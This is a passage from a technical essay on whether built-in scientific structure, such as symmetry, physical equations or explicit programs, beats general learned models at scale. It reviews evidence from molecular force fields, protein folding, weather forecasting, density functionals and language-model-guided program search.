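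In later work, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an honest predictor can be wrong because of misspecification (a hypothesis class that leaves out the truth), a bad prior, too little data or too little computation. Their arguments for its accuracy hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation. With finite data and computation, the system is meant to keep a safety margin and decline to answer when it is too uncertain. Each refusal would make it less competitive if a rival system could answer the question well.

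### Which case a science falls into

Learning theory provides an advance bound on estimation error but not on approximation error, which depends on what the world is like. Sterkenburg stresses this asymmetry and concludes that choosing a hypothesis class requires knowledge of the subject. The formula of Mohammad and colleagues has the same gap, because using it to find the crossover requires already knowing ε.

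The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method beats any other when results are averaged over every conceivable way the data could turn out. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), an earlier paper by Sterkenburg, concludes from this that every hypothesis class is a bad choice in some situations. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) argues that a preference for short descriptions should still succeed on all problems with some structure, which it considers the only ones anybody cares about. This argument supports a prior that favors short theories but not a cap on their length, because a structured problem may still need a long theory.

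A developer who picks too small a class of hypotheses at least has a good chance of noticing. Sterkenburg points out that if a class is simple enough for the amount of data, the error on the training data is a good guide to the true error. A very rich class, however, can fit the training data perfectly and still predict badly.

Physicists have strong evidence that some of their symmetries hold, at least to a very good approximation. Ecologists have much less reason to think that a short list of interactions covers an ecosystem, but they also have far less data, which strengthens the case for restricting the hypotheses. Even within one science, a restriction might work for predicting the effect of removing a species but fail for predicting next year's count. Where nobody knows how wrong an assumption is, researchers can train restricted and unrestricted models on the same problem at several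 sizes. They can then measure the scaling exponents, convert any gap into a compute multiplier, and check whether the curves are likely to cross.

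## Scaling experiments with and without built-in symmetry

The most careful comparisons of this kind use exact physical symmetries, which a designer can build into a network or leave out while changing little else.

A network with a built-in symmetry is called equivariant. For rotation, this means that rotating the input always rotates the output in the same way:

f(rotated input) = rotated f(input).

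When a water molecule is rotated by 90 degrees, the forces on its atoms rotate by 90 degrees too, while its energy, which has no direction, stays the same. A network that predicts these quantities from the atoms' positions should behave the same way. An equivariant network does so whatever its weights are, because its layers use only operations that preserve this behavior. An ordinary network has to learn it, usually through data augmentation, in which it trains on randomly rotated copies of the examples.

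### Colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues simulated 400,000 trajectories, each 96 steps long, in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. A network received the objects' positions at two moments and had to predict their positions at the next. The team compared an ordinary transformer with one whose internal quantities represent points, directions and rotations, and therefore turn and shift with the scene. Both networks ignored the order in which the parts of a scene were listed and moved each object as a rigid whole, so even the ordinary transformer had some structure built in.

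The team trained networks of many sizes on budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. For both the ordinary and the symmetric transformers, the lowest error for a budget of C operations was proportional to C^(−γ). The scaling exponent γ was 0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.236 for the symmetric one, a difference within the margin of error. At every budget, the symmetric transformer had roughly half the error. With an exponent of 0.268, the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error and match the symmetric one. This factor is the compute multiplier.

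This figure counts operations rather than training time. The symmetric transformer performs many small operations that leave the chips partly idle, so two models with the same nominal operation count could differ tenfold in training time. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most of a thirteenfold advantage. Brehmer and colleagues think better software would reduce the slowdown, but they did not show that it would eliminate it.

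The fits also don't show whether the advantage would last. Extrapolated from the central estimates, the two curves meet at about 10^27 operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested. But the exponents are uncertain enough that the curves may never meet.

In another experiment, the team fixed training compute at 10^18 operations and varied the amount of distinct training data by five orders of magnitude. The symmetric transformer's lead widened as data became scarcer. Data augmentation, which adds rotated copies of the examples, closed this gap when the ordinary transformer went through the data thousands of times. But when every example was new, augmentation made no difference and the symmetric transformer kept its lead. Augmentation made up for missing data but not for the extra computation an ordinary network needs.

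### Forces between atoms

Chemists can calculate the forces between atoms from quantum mechanics, but the calculation is slow, so they train neural networks to approximate it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network for one pass through 34 million examples from Open Molecules 2025, a public collection of such calculations. One kind had no built-in rotational symmetry, and the other three had it in different forms. The last column of the table follows from the exponent for computation.

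| Network | Geometric information it works with | Exponent for data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for computation | Computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 | 15 times |
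| eSEN | Finer directional patterns that turn with the molecule | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

Brehmer's two transformers stayed a roughly constant factor apart, but in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments the gap grew with compute. By the fitted laws, the unconstrained network's error is 1.3 times eSEN's at 10^15 operations, 2.4 times at 10^16 and 4.4 times at 10^17. The symmetric networks also improved faster when training was measured in hours on identical chips, so slow software did not cancel their advantage in this case.

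They also tried substitutes for built-in symmetry. In one, the training objective also penalized the unconstrained network when it failed to predict the correctly rotated answers for five rotated copies of each molecule. This made slightly better use of the data but left the exponent for computation unchanged. Each step took six times as many operations, so the network did worse for a given amount of computation. Averaging a trained network's predictions over many rotations helped only a little, and using more than about 32 rotations brought no further gain. When they trained on 1 percent of the data for 100 passes, augmentation prevented overfitting, but the exponent stayed at 0.14 and eSEN's lead continued to grow.

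These results count against the simplest version of the bitter lesson, in which a general network catches up once it has enough computation. But they do not show that symmetry alone produced the better exponents. The four networks also differ in depth, in the radius within which they include neighbouring atoms, and in how many atoms they model jointly. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh let eSEN represent finer directional patterns, its exponent improved, although both versions obeyed rotational symmetry exactly. Ruling out wrong answers cannot explain that improvement, which probably came from the more detailed description of geometry.

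### Why the two studies disagree about model size

The studies reached opposite conclusions about whether built-in symmetry makes a network improve faster with size when data are plentiful. In Brehmer's experiment, the part of the error due to limited size fell much faster for the ordinary transformer (an exponent of 0.909) than for the symmetric one (0.348). For molecules, the symmetric network, eSEN, had an exponent of 0.82, compared with 0.28 for the unconstrained network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note the conflict but say the tasks are not directly comparable.

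One of the three explanations Brehmer and colleagues suggest for their result fits the numbers well. Their symmetric transformer does well even when tiny because its basic operations already describe moving and turning bodies, so it needs very few weights to represent free flight and gravity. To improve further, it has to detect collisions precisely, which takes many ordinary weights in either design. According to their fits, the symmetric transformer's size-related error is about one twenty-fifth of the ordinary transformer's when both have 10,000 weights, and about half when both have a million. On this explanation, the symmetric transformer's exponent is low because it already does well at small sizes, not because symmetry limits how far it can improve.

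Molecules probably have no comparably easy part. The unconstrained molecular network also had a disadvantage unrelated to symmetry. It passes messages between neighbouring atoms, and it got worse with more layers in early tests, so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh kept it at five layers and increased only its width. They gave eSEN twelve layers. A different unconstrained design might have had a much better scaling exponent.

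### Unconstrained transformers on molecules

Later studies tried such designs. By then AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had already dropped built-in rotational symmetry. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) fed raw atomic coordinates to a network with the architecture of the language model Llama 2, giving it no information about rotation or about which atoms were neighbours. They compared their largest network, which had a billion weights, with an eSEN model of 6 million weights trained on the same 4 million molecules. Both used about the same computation, roughly 10^20 operations, because eSEN uses each weight many more times per atom. The transformer's energy error was 118 millielectronvolts against eSEN's 130, but its force error was 41 percent higher. For a system of 100 atoms, the transformer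 took 17 milliseconds and eSEN took 26.

This is far from what the earlier exponents would suggest. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's fits, extended to 10^20 operations, predict an unconstrained error more than 25 times eSEN's. The comparison is rough, because the data were different and a 6-million-weight eSEN may have been too small to use that much compute well. Still, it suggests that their lowest exponent applies to one unconstrained network, not to unconstrained networks in general.

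Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had tried a plain transformer, but its error stopped falling almost immediately. Kreiman and colleagues used a different training procedure. They first trained the network to predict rounded positions, forces and energies one after another, much as a language model predicts words, and only then trained it on exact values. They went through the data dozens of times with random rotations, and when training became unstable, they resumed it with smaller steps. Their largest run used about 200 times as much computation as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's largest unconstrained network. The earlier failure is therefore better evidence about the training procedure than about what a transformer can learn. By the end of training, when the molecule was rotated, the forces predicted by the billion-weight network rotated with it almost exactly (a similarity above 0.99, where 1 is perfect).

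The kind of symmetry penalty also matters. In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025) applied one to a transformer's internal representation instead of its final answers. A small second network predicts how the representation should change when the molecule rotates, and training penalises any mismatch. After five passes through a million molecules, the force error was 255 millielectronvolts per ångström, against 600 for the same transformer with augmentation alone. With 4 million molecules, the two were about equal on energy per atom, but the penalty still reduced the force error. With longer training, the penalised transformer performed comparably to symmetric models. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's negative result therefore applies to their particular penalty, which is close to augmentation. However, Elhag and colleagues did not show that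 their own penalty improves the exponent for computation.

Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, asked which symmetries a network can learn. They estimated how many transformed copies of a structure would cover each symmetry finely enough. Rotation would take about 20,000 copies, which is feasible when a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations. Shifting a structure within a modest repeating cell would take about a million, and relabelling 30 neighbouring atoms would take 30!, or about 10^32. Their network, PET, therefore has shifting and relabelling symmetry built in, as do nearly all modern networks of this kind, but has to learn rotation.

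Such counts may be too pessimistic. When Kreiman and colleagues deliberately gave their transformer an arbitrary ordering of the atoms, it learned to ignore the order almost completely, and shuffling the atoms changed the predicted energy by less than 5 percent of the network's usual error. They still do not recommend leaving this symmetry out, because building it in is easy. The symmetry is also certain to hold, so there is little to gain from making a network learn it. Whether to build in rotational symmetry is a harder choice, because doing so can slow the network down.

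On a benchmark of drug-like molecules and similar systems, PET had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven groups of test molecules and lower force errors on five. PET needed three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less computation, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total was about the same. On a benchmark for discovering stable materials, the two models performed almost equally well.

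Learned symmetry is only approximate, and small errors sometimes matter. One crystal form of titanium is unstable in these calculations, but its symmetry makes the forces cancel, so an equivariant network leaves the structure unchanged. PET's slight asymmetry pushed the crystal into a different structure. This may help when the goal is to find a stable material, but it is a problem when studying the original crystal. Bigi and colleagues could prevent it by removing the forces that break the crystal's symmetry. They also kept another physical constraint, conservation of energy, in the final networks. Networks that predict forces directly, instead of deriving them from an energy, run two to three times faster but often do worse in practical calculations, even when their test errors are as low.

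*A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (2026) most directly challenges the idea that structure matters more at scale. It describes a transformer trained on up to about 100 million examples. Its developers added and removed built-in assumptions at several scales. The assumptions helped small networks with little data, but they helped less as data and networks grew, and in some cases they hurt. Letting every atom exchange information with every other remained essential at all scales. This fits the bitter lesson closely, because that exchange is the component that restricts the network least.

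The advantage of learned symmetry extends beyond energies and forces. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) reports that PET matched or beat symmetric models on several electrical and magnetic properties of molecules, while needing less compute to run. PET could handle two to fourteen times as many atoms on the same chip, and its symmetry violations shrank as the network grew.

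Developers of symmetric networks have meanwhile worked on speed. Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, rewrote the software behind two older symmetric designs and reached leading speeds with excellent accuracy, even after training on extremely large datasets. *Platonic Transformers* (2025) gives an ordinary transformer exact symmetry, but only under a limited set of rotations, such as the twelve that leave a tetrahedron unchanged. On Open Molecules, it outperformed a small eSEN model that the same team trained for equally long.

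Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026), in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, review the field with Sutton's essay in mind and treat the question as unresolved. They add that these networks still lack scaling laws as reliable as those for language models. But the disagreement has narrowed. With millions of examples, repeated passes over the data and a good training procedure, unconstrained transformers match or slightly outperform symmetric networks. None of these studies shows a correct rotational symmetry making a network perform much worse. The extra computing time it requires seems to depend mainly on how well the software suits the chips, which engineers can improve.

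### Symmetry is not yet a theory

The symmetric networks in these experiments are still unstructured predictors. eSEN's weights are no easier to read than a language model's. Its design guarantees that the forces it predicts rotate with the molecule. A user can rely on this without inspecting the weights, but can't learn from it how strong the forces are or what causes them. Similarly, a network that treats the two species of mice alike could forecast well without showing whether they compete for food.

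Researchers can sometimes recover part of a theory from a trained network. Kreiman and colleagues measured how much their transformer used information from other atoms when processing each atom. In the early layers, this influence was roughly proportional to the inverse square of distance, as electrical force is, and in later layers it was roughly proportional to the inverse of distance, as electrical energy is. To test the method, they trained small transformers on invented worlds whose laws they had chosen. The measured exponents were in the right order, but far from the true values until the team used more data and larger networks. The team also knew which pattern to look for, whereas a scientist facing an unknown law would not.

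The experiments therefore support using correct constraints at large scale, but they provide much weaker evidence about theories written as programs. Experts knew the symmetry in advance and could state it exactly, which is the most favourable case for built-in structure. Both kinds of network also learned by gradient descent, so neither had to search through candidate programs, and that search may be the biggest disadvantage of an explicit theory.

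## The record in protein structure, weather and quantum chemistry

The symmetry experiments varied one design choice and held most other things equal. Researchers have made larger but less controlled comparisons in protein structure, weather forecasting and quantum chemistry, scoring methods with a lot of built-in knowledge against more general ones on the same public tests. But only weather forecasting compares an explicit theory, the equations of air flow, with unstructured predictors. In protein structure, the comparison is between specialised and general neural networks. In quantum chemistry, a neural network replaces only one term of an explicit theory.

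### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. In 2020, at a blind contest called CASP that is held every two years, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. AlphaFold 2 is a neural network with a lot of biology and geometry built in. For each protein, it uses an alignment, which is a table of related sequences from other organisms. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. It revises these entries so that the one for amino acids i and j fits the ones for i and k and for k and j, much as the sides of a triangle have to fit together. This takes a lot of computation, because a chain of 300 amino acids has 90,000 pairs and 27 million triples.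 The last stage, which places the atoms, has rotational symmetry built in.

AlphaFold 3 (2024) kept the alignments, the pair table and the triangles, but its final stage is a transformer. *SeedFold* (2025) notes that this transformer has no built-in invariance to rotating or shifting the protein.

Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple (2025) went much further in *SimpleFold*. Their network uses only standard transformer blocks and learns rotation from data augmentation. It gets its information about evolution from ESM2, a language model trained on protein sequences, instead of from alignments. The largest version has 3 billion weights and was trained on nearly 9 million structures. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. CAMEO22 has 183 proteins, and the CASP14 set has 70 harder ones.

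| Network | Alignments | Pair table and triangles | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |

SimpleFold nearly matches AlphaFold 2 on the easier proteins but falls well behind on the harder ones. The triangle updates are probably not the main reason, because ESMFold has them, relies on a protein language model as SimpleFold does, and does no better on the hard set. This suggests that AlphaFold 2's advantage comes from its alignments, which are more like extra data about each protein than a theory of folding. Wang and colleagues suggest two other reasons. AlphaFold 2 can use known structures of related proteins as templates, and it was trained to predict a single best structure rather than a range of plausible ones. The networks were also trained on different data, so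 the table isn't enough to determine what causes the gap.

More scale might close the gap, but the gains are shrinking. Enlarging SimpleFold from 100 million to 1.6 billion weights raised its CASP14 score from 0.611 to 0.712. Nearly doubling that size and using four times the data added only 0.008. SimpleFold does have an advantage with proteins that change shape when they bind another molecule. It scored 0.893 at reproducing both shapes, against 0.864 for AlphaFlow, a version of AlphaFold 2 retrained to produce varied answers.

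Developers of leading systems have mostly kept AlphaFold's specialised parts. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, 2025) reports that the large majority of methods in the 2024 round of CASP, especially the more successful ones, incorporated some version of AlphaFold. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that entrants collectively found the fold of every single-domain target. More recently, *TurboPairFormer* (2026) presents faster software for the triangle step, and *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (2026) describes a new network that still uses the pair table and triangles. According to the timetable of CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment*, modelling for the next blind comparison ended in August 2026 and the conference takes place in December.

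The record in protein structure therefore partly supports the bitter lesson. Developers could drop the symmetry without an obvious loss, but five years after AlphaFold 2, a plain transformer had not matched it on hard proteins.

### Average skill in weather forecasting

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture from cell to cell. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than a cell. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading model of this kind, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS).

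Learned models don't use these equations. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) uses the recent state of the atmosphere to predict its state six hours later, then repeats the step. Its successors GenCast (2024) and WeatherNext 2 (2025) produce ensembles, sets of forecasts whose spread indicates how likely each outcome is. ECMWF has run its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physical model, IFS, since 2025. A learned model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics chip, while IFS needs a supercomputer.

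Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared ensembles of temperature forecasts over land for the whole of 2022. They included WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast. They also tested IFS after a simple statistical correction of the kind that many weather services apply:

corrected mean = a + b × (IFS mean) + a seasonal term,

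corrected variance = γ + δ × (IFS variance).

The seasonal term has two coefficients, so the correction takes six numbers for each place and forecast length. The team fitted these numbers to data from two earlier years. The first two columns of results below are for forecasts three days ahead. The last column shows how often a record temperature was higher than every forecast in the ensemble, for forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

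| Forecast | Overall error compared with IFS | Error in the probability of a heat record compared with IFS | Heat records above the whole ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | – | 39–45% |
| IFS with correction | 14% lower | 14% lower | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 17% lower | 21% lower | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% lower | 24% lower | 9–17% |

The learned models are more accurate, but correcting IFS removes more than half of WeatherNext 2's overall advantage. WeatherNext 2's error is then about 13 percent lower. Because anyone can read the correction, this figure is a useful measure of how much less accurate an explicit theory is. It excludes computing time, where the learned models' advantage is much larger.

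NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that Google researchers published in 2024, solves the equations for large-scale air flow and uses neural networks for small-scale processes. Its ensemble roughly matched ECMWF's for forecasts of up to 15 days. But NeuralGCM works on a coarse grid and does not forecast the temperature near the ground, so Wessel and colleagues could not include it in their main comparison.

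### Record-breaking weather

Physical models ought to have an advantage in unprecedented weather. The equations of air flow hold at 45 degrees as well as at 35, while a neural network has been trained only on the past few decades of weather.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found such an advantage in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They collected cases from 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a location broke its 1979–2017 record for that month, including about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records. On average weather, GraphCast and most of the other learned models beat HRES, the high-resolution version of IFS. On the records, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length. The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts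 had a soft limit. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), one of the researchers called physical models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

Later work has shown that much of this result comes from how the team compared the forecasts. The learned models in the study give one number for each place and time, and they are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 degrees and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42. The models' best forecast is the average, 40. If the record is broken, that forecast is 2 degrees too low, and the shortfall looks larger when the test selects more extreme days. Testing only on record days also ignores false alarms, so a forecaster who always predicted 42 would look perfect.

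HRES is closer to that second forecaster, since it simulates one possible future instead of an average. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues counted both kinds of mistake in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026). Zhang had also led the original study. HRES missed 47 percent of heat records, and 65 percent of the records it forecast were false alarms. Microsoft's learned model Aurora missed 73 percent, but only 29 percent of the records it forecast were false alarms. HRES did best when the team scored only the days on which records fell, while the learned models generally did better on a score that also penalised false alarms. Once the team separated out each model's tendency to forecast too many or too few extremes, all the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes. An earlier paper led by Biegert, *Towards Fair Comparisons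 of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), had found somewhat more information in the learned forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the test on cases where both GraphCast and HRES forecast a record, and HRES still did better. But in a similar test, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (*Beyond the record*, 2026) found that the ranking for heat could reverse when they changed only the dataset they treated as the truth.

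Learned ensembles avoid the problem because they can give a record a fair probability even when their average forecast stays below it. In the comparison by Wessel and colleagues, both learned ensembles beat IFS on heat records, as the table shows. They also did so when the team checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Against the station measurements, WeatherNext 2's error in the probability of a record was 10 percent lower than IFS's at three days ahead and 19 percent lower at three and a half days.

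Van Velthoven and colleagues tested forecasts further beyond the old records. They compared four learned ensembles with IFS two days ahead, using a score that covers both the chance and the size of an exceedance. The learned ensembles scored 18 to 34 percent better than IFS at the old heat record, and 55 to 62 percent better at a threshold two standard deviations beyond it. But only 28 observations over land lay that far out, and IFS forecast such heat about eight times too often. Most of the learned models' lead came from avoiding false alarms. On the 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2 did 18 percent worse than IFS.

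The evidence for the learned models was stronger for cold. On about 200 equally extreme cases, WeatherNext 2's average error was about half that of IFS. The results for wind were mixed. Three of the four learned ensembles beat IFS at the old record, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, did 29 percent worse than IFS. Two of those three lost their lead in longer-range forecasts of the most extreme cases.

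So it is no longer generally true that physical models forecast extreme heat better, and the question remains open for extreme wind. These tests provide little evidence about conditions unlike any in the training data. Record heat in London may resemble an ordinary hot day in Madrid, and a network trained on global data has learned from many such days. Removing species B from the mouse island would be a more drastic change, and forecasts for the next week rarely involve changes of that kind.

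### Density functionals in quantum chemistry

The energy of a molecule's electrons determines whether the molecule is stable and how it reacts. The Schrödinger equation gives this energy in principle, but the computation needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Density functional theory reduces the computation by replacing the full description of the electrons with their density at each point in space. It splits the energy into several terms, and chemists can calculate all of them except the exchange-correlation energy, which covers the subtler quantum effects of the electrons on one another. An exact formula for this term exists in theory, but nobody knows what it is.

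For about sixty years people have designed approximate formulas, called functionals, by hand. The simplest use only the density and related quantities around each point. More accurate ones also use information about how distant electrons affect each other, which takes more computation. Doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the work by about 8 with the simplest functionals and by about 16 with hybrid functionals, the next class up in accuracy.

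Microsoft's Skala learns the missing term. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, write it as

E = −0.93 ∫ (ρ↑^(4/3) + ρ↓^(4/3)) f dr,

where ρ↑ and ρ↓ are the densities of the two kinds of electron (spin up and spin down) and f is the output of a neural network. If f were 1 everywhere, this would be the textbook exchange energy of a uniform gas of electrons. The network's job is to correct the textbook answer at each point, using information from elsewhere in the molecule. It has only about 385,000 weights.

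On GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 groups of chemical problems, the current version of Skala has a weighted average error of 2.80 kilocalories per mole. The best hybrid functional in the comparison has 3.23, and the best functional that needs a similar amount of computation to Skala has 5.56. Skala has the lowest error in 32 of the 55 groups. Reported errors are as low as 2.47 for some newer functionals with learned parts, but their developers trained them on part of the test. Chemists want errors below about 1, which none of these functionals achieves.

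Skala's gains are uneven, which suggests that it depends heavily on its data. Its most striking gain is on a group of artificial molecules, where its error was 2.6, compared with 14.5 for the best hybrid functional. The training set excluded the test molecules but contained other artificial ones. On different arrangements of 60 carbon atoms, however, Skala's error was 8.2, compared with 2.4 for B3LYP, a hybrid from the 1990s.

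The design combines built-in and learned knowledge. Luise and colleagues built in several known mathematical properties of the exact functional, including a limit on how low the energy can go, and kept a hand-designed correction for weak long-range attraction. But they left out the rule that one part of the energy must be positive. A version trained on a smaller dataset mostly broke this rule for the atoms they checked, while the version trained on the full dataset obeyed it. Sutton would predict this, since more data replaced a constraint that an expert could have written in. Yet the network still works within density functional theory, and nobody has trained it to rediscover that theory.

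### Where the structure went

The general methods in all three sciences learned from data that more structured methods had helped to produce. Less than 2 percent of SimpleFold's training structures came from experiments. These were taken from the Protein Data Bank, which biologists have built and curated over decades. Nearly all the rest were predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold that Wang and colleagues had filtered for confidence.

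Skala learned from about 400,000 energy differences, most of which Microsoft had computed with slow methods that approximate the Schrödinger equation directly. The force-field networks that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared also learned from quantum calculations.

Most learned weather models train on ERA5, ECMWF's hour-by-hour reconstruction of the atmosphere since 1940. To make it, a version of IFS produces a short forecast, software adjusts the forecast to fit the observations, and the cycle repeats. Where there are no measurements, the physical model fills the gap. The result depends noticeably on the model. Wessel and colleagues compared ERA5 with the starting fields of ECMWF's operational forecasts. For 2022, ERA5 contains about 623,000 cases of record heat and the operational fields about 796,000, but only 317,000 are in both. Most learned models also need a physical system to supply the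 starting state for each day's forecast, though some researchers have begun to forecast directly from observations.

In protein folding and quantum chemistry, much of the scientific structure moved from the model into the training data. One way to tell is whether a network can outperform the methods that produced its data. SimpleFold has not outperformed AlphaFold 2 on hard proteins. Skala is far faster than the calculations it learned from, but it can hardly become more accurate than they are, and it does badly where they are unreliable. On a test of 200 small molecules, its average error was 0.92 for the 183 that those calculations handle well and 1.23 overall, which implies an error of about 4.6 for the other 17.

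In weather, by contrast, the learned models now forecast better than IFS. They can do this because ERA5 also contains the observations, from which a network can learn how the atmosphere actually developed in cases where the approximate formulas for clouds were wrong. A general method therefore beat an explicit theory, although the theory was needed to produce its training data.

Learning from a theory's output resembles the amortized inference that Bengio proposes for the Scientist AI. Networks that learn to find causal graphs from synthetic examples also work this way. Skala is the closest match to Bengio's proposal. A chemist who doubts its answer for a small molecule can run the slow calculation and compare. The precedent suggests that a developer can keep an explicit theory and still have fast predictions if somebody has already found a good theory, as people had in quantum chemistry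 by 1926.

The three comparisons were also far from fair. Wessel and colleagues had to compare the 2022 version of IFS, which ECMWF has since upgraded to a finer grid, with a network designed about three years later. Nobody refitted the hand-designed functionals to Skala's 400,000 energies, so that comparison can't separate the benefit of a neural network from that of a much larger dataset. In protein structure, the comparison may instead favor AlphaFold, because many groups have refined its components and few have worked on plain transformers. Companies with very large computing budgets built most of the learned systems, so their choices affect which methods appear in the record.

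None of the winning networks provides a readable theory either. Posner and colleagues describe today's protein and weather networks as predictors that do not reveal the mechanisms behind what they predict. Researchers have found concepts inside ESM2 that biologists already knew, such as the sites where proteins bind other molecules. None of these contests included an AI that writes its own theories. People wrote the explicit theories that were tested, so the results do not measure how well a machine would do if it could search for better ones.

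## Language-model search that writes programs and checked proofs

AI systems can now write their own explicit theories. They do it best in mathematics and computer science, where a computer can quickly test what they write. Many use program search guided by a language model, in which the model proposes programs, a scorer tests them, and the best go back to the model for revision.

### The search loop

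The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and scores it. The system stores candidates in a database. In each round, it puts some of them into a prompt, and a language model proposes an edit. The evaluator runs and scores the edited program, and the system adds it to the database if it works and ranks high enough.

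Suppose the naturalist wants a program that forecasts species A. The evaluator runs each candidate on three years from the record and reports its average error. To keep the arithmetic simple, the counts contain no noise. The first program ignores species B:

```
food_A = 1 - A / 900
A = A + 0.4 * A * food_A
```

In round 1, the prompt contains this program and its errors. The language model, whose training text included plenty of ecology, changes the first line to `food_A = 1 - (A + B) / 900`. In round 2, the prompt contains both programs. Every year, one forecasts too many A mice and the other forecasts too few by the same amount, so the model tries a value in between, `food_A = 1 - (A + 0.5*B) / 900`.

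| A this year | B this year | A next year (actual) | First program | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 600 | 680 | 520 | 600 |
| 600 | 300 | 640 | 680 | 600 | 640 |
| 450 | 600 | 480 | 540 | 420 | 480 |
| Average error | | | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The first edit added the important idea, that B mice eat A's food, but did not improve the score. A loop that kept only higher-scoring programs would have discarded it. AlphaEvolve reduces this risk by keeping a varied database of programs. It can run several separate populations, or save the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

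Gradient descent can also fit the numbers in a program, so the language model doesn't have to guess them. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that describe how a player behaves in rock-paper-scissors. Each program could have at most ten adjustable numbers, which gradient descent fitted. If the mouse search had fitted its numbers this way, it could have reached 0.5 in the first round.

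### A neural searcher with an explicit product

The strongest argument against programs as a format was the amount of computation that blind search requires. AlphaEvolve repeats its loop only tens of thousands of times per problem, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) (roughly "AI offers solutions to century-old mathematical problems"). It needs so few repetitions because a language model proposes the edits.

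The language model is an unstructured predictor that writes explicit programs. Someone who believes the bitter lesson could therefore accept this approach, because a general method does the search and the format restricts only its output.

There is some evidence that better models make the search more efficient. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of samples from its language model, whereas thousands could be enough for AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve uses stronger language models, but it also edits larger pieces of code and gives the model more feedback, which probably explains part of the difference.

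These successes are weaker evidence on whether explicit theories predict as well as networks do. A mathematician who wants a proof, or an engineer who wants a faster algorithm, needs an explicit product anyway, so a network could not replace the program. But the naturalist would be happy with a network if it forecast the mice better. Discovering an unknown law from noisy data is also harder than improving a program that can be scored exactly.

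### From FunSearch to agents that run the search

FunSearch appeared in *Nature* in the winter of 2023–24. According to *ImprovEvolve* (2026), FunSearch evolved a single Python function that constructs a solution, while AlphaEvolve can change arbitrary blocks of code. One of FunSearch's results was a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. A cap set is a collection of points on a grid with three positions in each dimension, with no three points on a line.

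According to *AgentDiscover* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved the best known results on about a fifth of more than fifty open mathematical problems. In November 2025 a team that included the mathematician Terence Tao reported trying it on 67 problems. Dong-A Ilbo writes that it matched the best known solution on most of them and beat it on some. Kyu-Hwan Lee, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, told the newspaper that solutions in the form of code are easy to check, so two good ideas can lead to new research even if eight others are wrong.

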